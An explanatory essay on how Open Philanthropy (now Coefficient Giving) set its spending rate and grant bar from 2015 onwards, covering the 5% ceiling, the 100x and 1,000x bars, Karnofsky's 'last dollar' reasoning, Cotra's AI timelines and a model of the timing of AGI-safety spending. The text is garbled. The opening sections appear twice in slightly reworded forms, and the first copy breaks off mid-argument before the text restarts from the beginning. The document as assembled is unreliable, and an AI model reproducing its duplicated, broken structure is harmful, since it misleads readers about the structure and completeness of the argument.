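# Open Philanthropy's spending rate and how AI timelines shaped its choice to give now or later

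## The funder and its first spending rule, 2015 to 2016

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches where large donors can do the most good and recommends grants for them to make. Its main clients have been Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes and leave no endowment, which foundations call spending down.

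A plan to spend down all the money doesn't settle when to spend it. Every year Open Philanthropy must choose a spending rate (the share of the available money to give away) and a bar (how good a grant must be to beat keeping the money). Both depend on guesses about the future, including AI timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It isn't obvious whether short timelines should lead a funder to give sooner or later, because money may be useless after transformative AI arrives, or it may be worth more than ever in the few years before.

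Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 and that publishes a short list of "top charities", most of them in global health. GiveWell (2012) described its collaboration with Good Ventures as "teamwork without mergers", and the two became partners on what they called the Open Philanthropy Project. By June 2017 Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were separate organisations, and Open Philanthropy (2017) explained at a research event that this was because it worked mainly for major donors. In 2015 and 2016, however, the same small group of people advised the public on which charities to support and one very rich couple on how much to give those same charities, and this overlap caused much of the trouble described below.

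### Now or later

Benjamin Hoffman's *GiveWell: A Case Study in Effective Altruism* gives a simple model of the choice. Hoffman had worked with both organisations before criticising them. Suppose the fund earns 6% a year, while the good a dollar does falls by 10% a year because the world's poorest people are getting richer. A year's delay then multiplies the money by 1.06 and divides its usefulness by 1.10, a net loss of about 4%, so the donor should give at once. If the two rates were swapped, waiting would be better that year and every year after.

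In a field that a funder has just discovered, however, real opportunities get better for a while rather than decaying at a fixed rate, because the funder is learning which projects are good. Much of that learning comes from making grants, so a funder that waits learns less.

### A ceiling of 5% and a floor of 100x

The first written rule appeared in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). It had a budget and a benchmark.

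The budget was 5% of available capital a year. GiveWell expected the percentage to rise until Open Philanthropy reached its full staff and skill, when giving would also peak. Until then it wanted a "relatively small percentage", and it chose 5% for two reasons. First, US law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much, so a funder below 5% is giving slowly compared with its peers. The law hardly applied to Tuna and Moskovitz, who held most of the money as personal wealth. Second, the couple could expect their investments to return roughly 5% a year after inflation, so giving away only the return would keep the fortune about the same size and leave nearly every later option open.

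The benchmark was that a grant should do clearly more good than giving the same sum in cash to extremely poor people, as the charity GiveDirectly does. GiveWell reasoned that a donor could give away huge amounts this way at any time in the next couple of decades, so there was no point in funding anything worse.

Applying this to criminal justice reform in the United States, for example, requires comparing the value of a dollar there with its value in rural Kenya. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. If well-being is ln(*c*) for a person who lives on *c* dollars a year, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*. Open Philanthropy worked through the figures in a 2019 post. GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, compared with an American average of about $34,000. After subtracting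 10% for overhead, the money that doubles one American's income for a year doubles the incomes of about 106 recipients. A grant that benefits Americans therefore had to produce at least $100 of benefit for each dollar spent, a bar known as "100x". The bar for such grants later rose to 1,000x and beyond. GiveWell relaxed the test for early grants in unfamiliar causes, where the purpose was to learn.

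The 5% ceiling appears to have had almost no effect on spending in 2015 and 2016. Forbes put the fortune at about $10 billion in 2016, which would make the ceiling about $500 million a year. In 2015 Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million in grants. That figure must exclude GiveWell's top charities, since the recommendation for them alone came to $44.4 million. In 2016 it finished investigating over $100 million in grants, and the recommendation for top charities was $50 million, for a total of perhaps 1.5% of the fortune. GiveWell said in 2015 that it was short of time relative to money, and the spending rate in those years depended mostly on how many grants a small staff could investigate.

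The top charities were the exception, since GiveWell had already investigated them about as thoroughly as it could. It thought most of them were comfortably better than cash transfers, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell didn't want Good Ventures to fill every funding gap, because that would have left GiveWell with nothing to recommend to individual donors, who were on course to give tens of millions of dollars that year. It considered having Good Ventures top up whatever individuals left unfunded, which would have made their gifts pointless, or match them dollar for dollar, which would have let them direct the foundation's money. It settled on "splitting", in which Good Ventures would pay a share fixed in advance. Good Ventures would fund all of the most urgent gaps ($24.9 million) or half of all the gaps that beat the benchmark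 and suited individual donors, whichever was more. The second amount was larger, at $44.4 million.

### The last dollar

A year later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) kept the ceiling but no longer trusted cash transfers as the benchmark, because they are only a lower bound on the good that saved money can do. A dollar saved this year adds to the fund's final grants, made when the money is running out, and those might do much more good than cash transfers. Karnofsky called this dollar the "last dollar" and asked how much good it would do, since a grant today has to do more.

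GiveWell then rated its top charities, GiveDirectly aside, at 3 to 7 times as cost-effective as cash. Under the 2015 rule Good Ventures should therefore have given them as much as the budget and the split allowed. But Karnofsky could imagine several ways in which something better might turn up for billions of dollars. He might come to put far more weight on future generations, or on animals. Some outstanding cause, such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, might become able to absorb that much. Or it might be something nobody had thought of. He gave each of these four an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is

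1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

and 0.34 × 5 ≈ 1.7. A saved dollar would then be worth 1.7 times a dollar given to the top charities today, even if it did no good whatever in the other 66% of cases.

Karnofsky offered this as "one very rough way of thinking", and the result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies at a time, with every other outcome still counted as worthless.

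| Assumption | Chance of the better use | Value of a saved dollar (top charities today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent 10% chances, five times as good | 34% | 1.7 |
| Only two of the four are live possibilities | 19% | 0.95 |
| All four stand or fall together | 10% | 0.5 |
| Two must come true to absorb all the money | 5% | 0.26 |
| Four independent chances, 2.5 times as good | 34% | 0.86 |

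Assuming full independence looks too generous, because a person who comes to care much more about future generations will also tend to see more worth funding in AI risk, and both views require the same tolerance of speculative argument. The fourth row matters too. It follows from Hoffman's point that when one reserve is held for several contingencies, the first part of the money is quite likely to be used and the next part much less likely. Karnofsky's calculation works for the *last* dollar only if a single new use can absorb all the remaining money.

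The factor of five could be wrong in either direction. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), published two weeks earlier, Karnofsky guessed that for causes like AI risk, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If returns follow a power curve with that property, each tenfold increase in spending cuts the value of the marginal dollar to a fifth. A cause that looks five times as good as the top charities at $30 million a year would then only match them at $300 million. For animals, the factor looks far too low. By Karnofsky's rough figures, campaigns against cages for hens did 100 to 1,000 times as much good as the best global health charity, even for someone who values a human life-year at 10 to 100 times a chicken's.

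What rescues the conclusion, I'd say on balance, is the part that the sum leaves out.

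## The funder and its first spending rule, 2015 to 2016

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches where large donors can do the most good and recommends grants to them. Its main clients have been Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth while they are alive and leave no endowment, which foundations call spending down.

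Spending down settles how much Open Philanthropy will give in total, but not when. Every year it must choose a spending rate (the share of the available money to give away) and a bar (how good a grant must be before it beats keeping the money). Both depend on guesses about the future, including some about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines. It isn't obvious whether they should lead a funder to give sooner or later. If transformative AI is close, money may be useless after it arrives, or it may be worth more than ever in the few years before.

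Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 and that publishes a short list of "top charities", most of them in global health. GiveWell (2012) described its collaboration with Good Ventures as "teamwork without mergers", and the partners came to call their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project. At a research event in June 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it and GiveWell had become separate organisations because it worked mainly for major donors. In 2015 and 2016, though, largely the same people were advising the public on which charities to support and one very rich couple on how much to give those charities. Much of the criticism described below arose from that overlap.

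### Now or later

Benjamin Hoffman, who had worked with both organisations before criticising them, gives a simple model of the choice in *GiveWell: A Case Study in Effective Altruism*. Suppose the fund earns 6% a year, but the cost of doing the same amount of good rises by 10% a year because the world's poorest people are getting richer. After a year's delay, the fund can do about 4% less good (1.06 / 1.10 ≈ 0.96), so the donor should give at once. If the two rates were reversed, waiting would be better that year and every year after.

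However, real opportunities don't decay at a fixed rate. They get better for a while in a field that is new to the funder, because the funder is learning which projects are good. Much of that learning comes from making grants, so a donor who waits learns less.

### A ceiling of 5% and a floor of 100x

The first written rule appeared in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). It had a budget and a benchmark.

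The budget was 5% of available capital a year. GiveWell expected the percentage to rise until Open Philanthropy reached its full staff and skill, when giving would peak. Until then it wanted a "relatively small percentage", and it had two reasons for choosing 5%. First, US law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much, so a funder that gives less is giving slowly compared with its peers. (The law had little effect on Tuna and Moskovitz, who held most of the money as personal wealth.) Second, 5% was roughly the return, after inflation, that the couple could expect on their investments. Giving away only the return would keep the fortune about the same size and leave nearly every later option open.

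The benchmark was that a grant should do clearly more good than giving the same amount of cash to extremely poor people, as the charity GiveDirectly does. GiveWell reasoned that a donor could give away very large amounts this way at any time in the next couple of decades, so there was little point in funding anything worse.

Applying this to a cause such as criminal justice reform in the United States requires comparing a dollar for an average American with a dollar for a GiveDirectly recipient. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. If well-being is ln(*c*) for a person who lives on *c* dollars a year, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*. Open Philanthropy worked through the figures in a 2019 post. GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, while the American average was about $34,000.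 After a 10% deduction for overhead, the money that doubles one American's income for a year doubles the incomes of about 106 recipients. The bar was therefore "100x", meaning that a grant that benefits Americans had to produce at least $100 of benefit for each dollar spent. GiveWell relaxed the test for early grants in unfamiliar causes, where the purpose was to learn. The bar later rose to 1,000x and beyond.

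The 5% ceiling hardly mattered, judging by the available figures. Forbes put the fortune at about $10 billion in 2016, which would make the ceiling about $500 million a year. In 2015 Open Philanthropy completed investigations of less than $20 million of grants. That figure must exclude GiveWell's top charities, since the recommendation for those alone was $44.4 million. In 2016 Open Philanthropy completed investigations of over $100 million of grants, and the recommendation for top charities was $50 million, together perhaps 1.5% of the fortune. GiveWell wrote in 2015 that it was short of time relative to money. The spending rate in those years depended mostly on how many grants a small staff could investigate.

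The top charities were the exception, since GiveWell had already investigated them about as thoroughly as it could. Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to more than $100 million. But if it filled every gap, GiveWell would have nothing to recommend to individual donors, from whom it expected tens of millions of dollars that year. GiveWell considered having Good Ventures fund whatever individuals didn't, but that would have made their gifts pointless. It also considered having Good Ventures match individuals' gifts dollar for dollar, but that would have let them steer the foundation's money. It settled on "splitting", in which Good Ventures would pay a share fixed in advance. That share would be all of the most urgent gaps ($24.9 million) or half of all the gaps that beat the benchmark and suited individual donors, whichever was more. The second amount was larger, at $44.4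 million.

### The last dollar

A year later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) kept the ceiling but no longer trusted cash transfers as the benchmark, because they are only a lower bound on what saved money can do. A dollar saved this year adds to the fund's final grants, made when the money is running out, and those grants might do much more good than cash transfers. Karnofsky called this the "last dollar" and asked how much good it would do, since a grant made today has to do more.

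GiveWell then rated its top charities, GiveDirectly aside, at 3 to 7 times as cost-effective as cash. By the reasoning of 2015, Good Ventures should therefore have given them as much as the budget allowed. But Karnofsky could imagine several ways in which something better might turn up for billions of dollars. He might come to put far more weight on future generations, or on animals. Some outstanding cause, such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, might become able to absorb that much. Or it might be something nobody had thought of. He gave each of these four an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is

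1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

and 0.34 × 5 ≈ 1.7. A saved dollar would then be worth 1.7 times a dollar given to the top charities today, even if it did no good whatever in the other 66% of cases.

Karnofsky offered this as "one very rough way of thinking", and the result depends heavily on the inputs. The table varies one input at a time and still counts every other outcome as worthless.

| Assumption | Chance of the better use | Value of a saved dollar (top charities today = 1) |
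|---|---|---|
| Four independent 10% chances, five times as good | 34% | 1.7 |
| Only two of the four are live possibilities | 19% | 0.95 |
| All four stand or fall together | 10% | 0.5 |
| Two must come true to absorb all the money | 5% | 0.26 |
| Four independent chances, 2.5 times as good | 34% | 0.86 |

Treating the contingencies as fully independent looks too generous. A person who comes to care much more about future generations will also tend to see more worth funding in AI risk, and both views require the same tolerance of speculative argument. The size of each opportunity also matters. Hoffman points out that when one pot of money is held for several contingencies, the first part is fairly likely to be used and the next part much less so. Karnofsky's calculation works for the *last* dollar only if a single new opportunity can absorb all the remaining money.

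The factor of five could be wrong in either direction. Two weeks earlier, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky had guessed that for causes like AI risk, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If returns follow a smooth power curve with that property, each tenfold increase in spending cuts the value of the marginal dollar to a fifth. A cause that looks five times as good as the top charities at $30 million a year would then only match them at $300 million. For animals, though, five looks far too low. Karnofsky roughly estimated that campaigns against cages for hens did 100 to 1,000 times as much good as GiveWell's top charity, even for someone who values a human life-year at 10 to 100 times a chicken's.

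The best defence of the conclusion is that saved money still has some use even if no better one appears, which the sum leaves out. If the top charities have equally good gaps in twenty years, the saved dollar can go to them, and even the case where the four possibilities either all come true or all fail comes to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. If only cash transfers remain, at about a fifth of the value, the same case comes to 0.68 and giving now is better. The answer therefore depends on how fast today's good opportunities disappear, which Karnofsky's illustration doesn't include. He had "very low confidence" in the result and said that most of his change of mind came from reflection and discussion.

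### AI as a reason to wait

In 2016 the prospect of transformative AI was a reason to keep money in hand, because it was one of the things that might raise the value of the last dollar. Karnofsky put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within 20 years and already regarded work on its risks as an outstanding cause, but he lacked things to fund. He thought that several years later AI might look "more robustly imminent" and there might be billions of dollars' worth of risk-reduction grants to make, partly because Open Philanthropy was trying to build the field. The billion-dollar AI budget came a decade later, in 2026.

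Hoffman uses AI safety as an example of a field where giving opportunities first improve and then collapse. In this model, a funder should save its money or make small grants to learn while the field is young. Once AI approaches human level and progress speeds up, the chances to spend usefully vanish quickly, so the funder should have spent most of its money by then. The same belief about timelines is therefore a reason to save in one year and to spend quickly in another.

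### Why giving continued

On its own, the new view of the last dollar's value implied giving the top charities as little as possible, but Karnofsky recommended giving them $50 million, a little more than the year before.

Part of the explanation is what Karnofsky called worldview diversification, which meant putting substantial money behind each set of debatable beliefs, about facts, morals or method, that he found highly plausible. This can do more expected good than funding only the best worldview, if returns diminish fast enough. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money does twice the good. Spending everything on the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an even split yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He also valued keeping staff in several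 causes in case his views changed.

But these arguments covered only the first $10–20 million for the top charities. Karnofsky justified the rest by what he called conservatism. His view of the last dollar had just reversed and might reverse again, and the gap between the least and the most that Good Ventures might sensibly give was over $100 million a year. Charities and other donors cannot plan around a funder whose giving changes that much, so he wanted to change allocations about once a year and make cuts slowly. He also felt that a person giving away billions would be wrong to give nothing to proven ways of helping the poor while saving for speculative projects. Coordination with other donors, which had determined the 2015 figure, played no part in this figure.

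The $50 million was roughly the same as the previous year's figure. Karnofsky conceded that he had spent too much of his time in 2016 on coordination and too little on the question of the "last dollar". In early 2018 Open Philanthropy gave up on using a single benchmark and planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity" of the kind GiveWell recommends. Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more.

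### Two objections

Hoffman thought Good Ventures should not partly fund the top charities. It should fill their funding gaps completely if they would do more good with the money than the last dollar it would ever spend, and otherwise give them nothing. In 2015 Karnofsky's best guess had been that current opportunities were better than that last dollar, so by Hoffman's reasoning Good Ventures should have funded the charities in full. It could also afford to. Hoffman estimated that their whole funding gap was at most a couple of hundred million dollars, about 2% of the fortune and less than it would earn in a year.

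He was right about affordability; the 5% budget had plenty of room. The disagreement was about the donors Good Ventures would displace. Hoffman argued that people who pick the same charity as you probably have a decent second choice, so crowding them out does little harm. Karnofsky replied that in 2015 the last dollar had looked only slightly worse than the top charities, that the displaced donors' money would have done less good elsewhere, and that full funding would have been hard to reverse. This is a coherent defence of the $44.4 million but not of the $50 million, because by then Karnofsky thought the last dollar was probably better than the top charities. Hoffman's reasoning then implied giving them nothing, and Karnofsky's only remaining argument against that was the case for moving slowly.

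The other objection came from Milan Griffes, a former GiveWell employee. In *Should Good Ventures focus on current giving opportunities* (2016), he tried to settle whether to give now or later with openly made-up numbers. He gave a probability and a value to each of five scenarios for the next 30 years. Four favoured giving now: continued improvement (56%, value 2), strong AI that ends scarcity (5%, value 100), catastrophe from AI (2%, value 0) and catastrophe from something else (7%, value 0). Stalled progress (30%, value 1) favoured waiting. Weighting each value by its probability gave totals of 6.12 for now and 0.3 for later, and 5 of the 6.12 came from the scenario in which AI ends scarcity.

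A commenter pointed out that the method doesn't work. Griffes added up how good each world would be instead of how much difference the timing of a gift would make in each. A world without scarcity may be a hundred times better than this one, but that doesn't make a bednet bought in 2016 a hundred times more valuable. Griffes largely agreed and said he had reached no solid conclusions.

Griffes's qualitative point, that money may be useless after strong AI whether things go well or badly, holds despite the arithmetic. Open Philanthropy's closest thing to a reply was Karnofsky's update seven weeks later. Griffes had estimated a 7% chance that AI would bring either abundance or catastrophe within 30 years. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but still leaned towards saving because he was thinking about what there might be to fund in the years just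 before it arrived.

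## The spending model, the last dollar and the "most important century", 2019 to mid-2022

In 2019 Open Philanthropy raised its bar for new programmes from 100x to roughly 1,000x. It rated cash transfers at about 100x, and GiveWell's top charities still had unfilled funding gaps that looked ten times as good, so there was little point in funding anything worse. It also expected to find enough other grants of that quality to meet its spending targets.

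### The unit behind the bar

One "x" is the good that a dollar does for someone who earns $50,000 a year. At 1,000x, each dollar does as much good as giving that person $1,000. Open Philanthropy still assumed, as in its earlier rule, that the value of income is logarithmic, so a 1% rise is worth the same to everyone. A 1% rise for someone on $50,000 is $500, so raising 100 people's incomes by 1% for a year counts as $50,000 of benefit, however poor they are.

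Open Philanthropy also puts a dollar value on health, which it measures in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness. In November 2021 it doubled the value of averting a DALY from $50,000 to $100,000, partly because families surveyed in rural Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. A grant that averts a DALY for $100 therefore produces benefits worth 1,000 times its cost, which just meets the bar.

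At the old value, a grant had to avert a DALY for $50 to reach 1,000x. Open Philanthropy kept the 1,000x figure but changed the unit, which lowered the bar, though not for programmes that only raise incomes. For GiveWell's usual mix of higher incomes and saved lives, the old bar would have been about 1,300x in the new units, so staying at 1,000x lowered the bar by roughly a fifth.

Open Philanthropy lowered the bar largely because it expected more money to be available. It assumed that doubling the funding for GiveWell's recommendations cuts the value of the marginal dollar by about 23%, and by 2021 it expected about twice as much funding for them as it had in 2019. Alexander Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced $300 million for that year, up from $100 million, and tentatively planned $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023. GiveWell could have immediately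 spent everything it expected to raise in 2021, but chose to carry about $110 million into the next year because it expected to find much better grants later than those still available.

### Ranking fifty years of grants

Berger attributed part of the lower bar to better modelling of when to spend. Karnofsky (2020), in *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, had already described an early version. It was a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy explained the idea through a procedure that it could follow if it knew every future grant:

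1. List every grant it could make over the next 50 years and rank them by the good each dollar does. The 50 years reflect the founders' wish to spend down within their lifetimes.
2. Discount future costs by the return on investments. At 7% a year, $1 million becomes about $2 million in ten years, so a $2 million grant in 2032 uses up the same resources as a $1 million grant in 2022. To rank equally, the two must do the same amount of good.
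3. Set money aside for the best grant, then the next best, and continue down the list until the money runs out.
4. Take the last grant funded as the bar for all the others.

Open Philanthropy couldn't list the grants that would be available in 2060, so it simulated the forces that would make future grants better or worse. Its best opportunities would shrink as child mortality and poverty fell, and new funders might take some of them. Waiting would earn investment returns and give research time to find new opportunities. In the simulation, the best policy was to spend roughly 8 to 10% of the remaining assets each year. This applied only to the money meant for grants like GiveWell's, and the bar for funding was the level at which the grants that met it would add up to that year's amount.

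Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained why the answer was a constant share in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. If the money grows by a fixed percentage each year and opportunities decline by a fixed percentage, the best share to give is fixed too. Depending on the two rates, it can be anything from nothing to nearly everything. The rule can't hold to the very end, though, because it always leaves some money unspent. A fund that gives away 9% a year and then earns 7% on the rest shrinks by about 2.6% a year, and after 50 years it still has about a quarter of its starting value.

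The model was a more complex version of one by the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell (2020) found that a patient philanthropist among less patient funders often does best by investing everything until they are rich enough to shape the whole field's spending. Open Philanthropy's version allowed for a deadline, which Tuna and Moskovitz had set for the organization.

The optimum was also very flat. Open Philanthropy estimated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would do only about as much harm as wasting $5 million. At the optimum, an extra dollar does equal good everywhere, so misplacing the first dollar does no harm and the loss builds slowly. The total loss is roughly the misplaced sum times half the resulting gap in marginal value, so a loss of $5 million on $100 million implies a gap of about 10%. With the bar at 1,100–1,200x, the model gave an allocation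 of $250–450 million for 2022, and Open Philanthropy chose $350 million.

In 2020, a range of spending levels looked almost equally good. The founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, preferred to spend faster if all else was equal, so Karnofsky recommended $100 million, a round number at the top of the range.

Open Philanthropy said in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that it hoped to publish the model, but it appears never to have done so. None of the inputs it named concerns AI, although it didn't claim to have named them all. Years later, Coefficient Giving cited AI progress as a secondary reason to spend global health money faster.

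A rough calculation suggests how much the omission mattered. In the simplest model of this kind, with no deadline, the best share to give each year is

*r* + (*d* − *r*) / 0.375,

where *r* is the return on investments, *d* is the rate at which a given amount of spending loses value each year, and 0.375 is the exponent behind the 23% figure above. With *r* at 7%, a share of 9% implies that *d* is 7.75%. Cotra then put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 12–15%, or about 0.9% a year. If its arrival made later health grants pointless, that 0.9% would add to *d*, and the best share would rise to about 11.4%. The 2022 allocation would go from $350 million to roughly $440 million, a difference that by Open Philanthropy's own estimate hardly matters. Much shorter timelines would change the answer a lot, and higher investment returns on the way to transformative AI would pull it back down.

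### A floor for longtermist money

Cotra worked on the last dollar for the catastrophic risks portfolio, which Open Philanthropy then called "longtermist". It covers AI safety, biosecurity and related work. The whole fortune could go to very poor people as cash, but Open Philanthropy didn't know whether work against human extinction could absorb anything like that much. If it couldn't, there was less reason to reserve the money for it.

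Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could take billions with roughly steady returns, and settled on faster responses to new pathogens. The money would pay for measures including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, stockpiles, and tools to detect and sequence a new virus on the spot. She assumed that the world would develop these abilities eventually, so the funding would only bring them forward by several months or a year. The benefit was avoiding some fraction of the extinction risk from pathogens during that time.

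This came to about $200 trillion per world saved, a figure reached by dividing billions of dollars by a very small reduction in risk. It is equivalent to spending $20 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra thought the price quite good "in some sort of cosmic sense", since it was less than two years of the world's output.

She also meant it to be conservative. In practice Open Philanthropy would spread its money over several areas, and at the time it thought AI safety was more cost-effective than biosecurity. She chose biosecurity because the work is expensive and there were many scientists to hire, whereas the AI safety field was so small that she couldn't be sure of finding anyone to fund.

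Some readers thought the $20 billion was Open Philanthropy's actual bar and were baffled that it wasn't funding projects that looked far better. The figure also compares poorly with global health if only people alive today count. 0.01% of 8 billion people is 800,000 lives, or $25,000 per life, about five times what a good malaria charity needs to save one. Spending at that rate beats global health only for someone who also values future generations.

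Reading the figure as a floor on the value of the last dollar resolves the confusion. It can rule out grants below it, but it can't show that a grant above it deserves the money, because the real last dollar may do even more good. Karnofsky had stopped relying on cash transfers in 2016 for the same reason. Cotra said the estimate hadn't changed near-term spending, which depended on finding suitable grantees. She had begun a second estimate that split the money among about ten AI-focused projects.

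### AI forecasts and the "most important century"

Cotra expected the best longtermist budget to peak roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, rather than stay a constant share. Before the peak, funders would know less about how things would go and have fewer people to fund. After it, there might be so much other money that theirs would matter less.

This made the date important, but Open Philanthropy had commissioned its forecasts mainly to decide *where* the money should go. In 2018 and early 2019 it was planning to increase its giving towards its peak level and wanted to know which causes should get most of the increase. Cotra thought AI timelines were about the most urgent factual question for that decision.

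Cotra's 2020 forecast starts from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second to match the brain, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because human designs in comparable fields tend to be somewhat worse than evolved ones. She then worked out how much computing it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and the possible answers covered about 20 orders of magnitude. But algorithms were becoming more efficient, she expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and developers could eventually spend up to 1% of GDP on a project. Together, these trends would let developers afford most of the amounts in that range within decades. She estimated a 12–15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a 50% chance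 by 2055 and a 70–80% chance this century.

Tom Davidson, another researcher there, extrapolated from how long other ambitious research goals had taken, without considering the technology itself. His 2021 report put the probability at about 8% by 2036. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and her probability for 2036 to about 35%. Open Philanthropy has said that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

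Karnofsky drew on this work in his "most important century" series, published on his personal blog in 2021. He argued that AI might automate the research that produces new technology, speeding up science dramatically and bringing a deeply unfamiliar future within decades. The people and AI systems in charge at that point might determine what happens for an extremely long time, including whether and how civilisation spreads through the galaxy. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He ended with a "call to vigilance", asking readers to do whatever was clearly useful now and otherwise to get into a better position to act later.

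In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky said longtermists lacked a long list of concrete things they wanted to change, which made it hard to "push out money the way that we hopefully later will". He compared the movement to a new organisation still working out what it is trying to do, and said that stage is the wrong time to raise a lot of money or hire a lot of people. The interview also covered the search for "money pits", cost-effective projects that could absorb hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

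If this century is the one that matters, holding money for the next one makes little sense, and the founders had ruled out very patient saving anyway. But that doesn't settle when to spend within the century. The peak would fall between 2045 and 2050 on Cotra's 2020 median, and between 2030 and 2035 on her 2022 median. If transformative AI came in 2036, the peak would start in 2026. A funder who took all of these dates seriously would keep most of the money for the moment while spending enough to be ready for an early date. It would also need to spend early on training researchers and starting organisations, since otherwise there would be few people to fund when the peak came.

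### "Just over 1%"

Critics thought Open Philanthropy was spending much too slowly, and often cited a figure of 1% of assets a year. This matches an estimate in Benjamin Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), which covered all of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Todd estimated that the movement gave $420 million a year and had about $46 billion in committed funds. Of those funds, $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a new cryptocurrency exchange, who could not yet easily sell their shares. The rate for Open Philanthropy alone was similar. It gave about 60% of the total, or some $250 million, and had $22.5 billion in committed funds, which works out to 1.1%.

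The comparison exaggerates a real gap a little, because it sets average giving from 2017 to 2019 against assets in mid-2021, after a boom in technology shares. In a survey at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median target was 3% a year, and 80,000 Hours expected the founders would need to give about $1 billion a year fairly soon to spend everything in their lifetimes. That seems right, since at a 5% return after inflation, spending down $22.5 billion in equal amounts over 50 years takes about $1.2 billion a year.

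One critic argued that waiting to give could make sense for bednets but not for AI safety. With bednets, the critic reasoned, investments might grow faster than the poorest countries' economies. But private spending on AI research had grown by 27% a year since 2015, and the critic doubted that safety work was keeping up. If human-level AI might come by 2060, the time to influence it was already limited.

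Open Philanthropy defended its spending rate mostly by pointing to limited capacity. After its grants reached $200–300 million a year in 2017, it held them steady for several years while it evaluated its work and built up its staff. Its defenders added that trusted AI safety organisations already had enough money, and that funding untested ones might do harm. This was a fair description of the field in 2021, but it explains a low spending rate better than it justifies one, because a funder can hire more grantmakers and pay people to enter a field. Limited capacity is also a weak excuse in global health before 2021, when GiveWell's charities could have used more money.

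### A spending model with AI timelines

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published in October 2022, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the kind of model that the critics wanted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They imagined a single funder in control of all the money for AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion. The funder can invest the money or spend it on research into making AI safe and on influence over the companies and governments that develop AI.

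Both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence adds 1.15 times as much influence. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and costs more as others compete for it. Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, *S*, and the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that level is an S-shaped curve:

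*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for even odds, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The funder chooses its spending to maximise the average of *Q* over the possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes and similar risks. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030 were roughly as follows.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
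|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Every figure is above what funders were then spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3%. Timelines matter most when safety is hard, because small amounts of preparedness then achieve almost nothing. With decades to go, the funder can save until it can buy enough preparedness to make a substantial difference, but with AGI expected in 2030 it has to try at once. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms when the median AGI date was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty. The gain was under 2% when the median was 2050 and the problem was hard.

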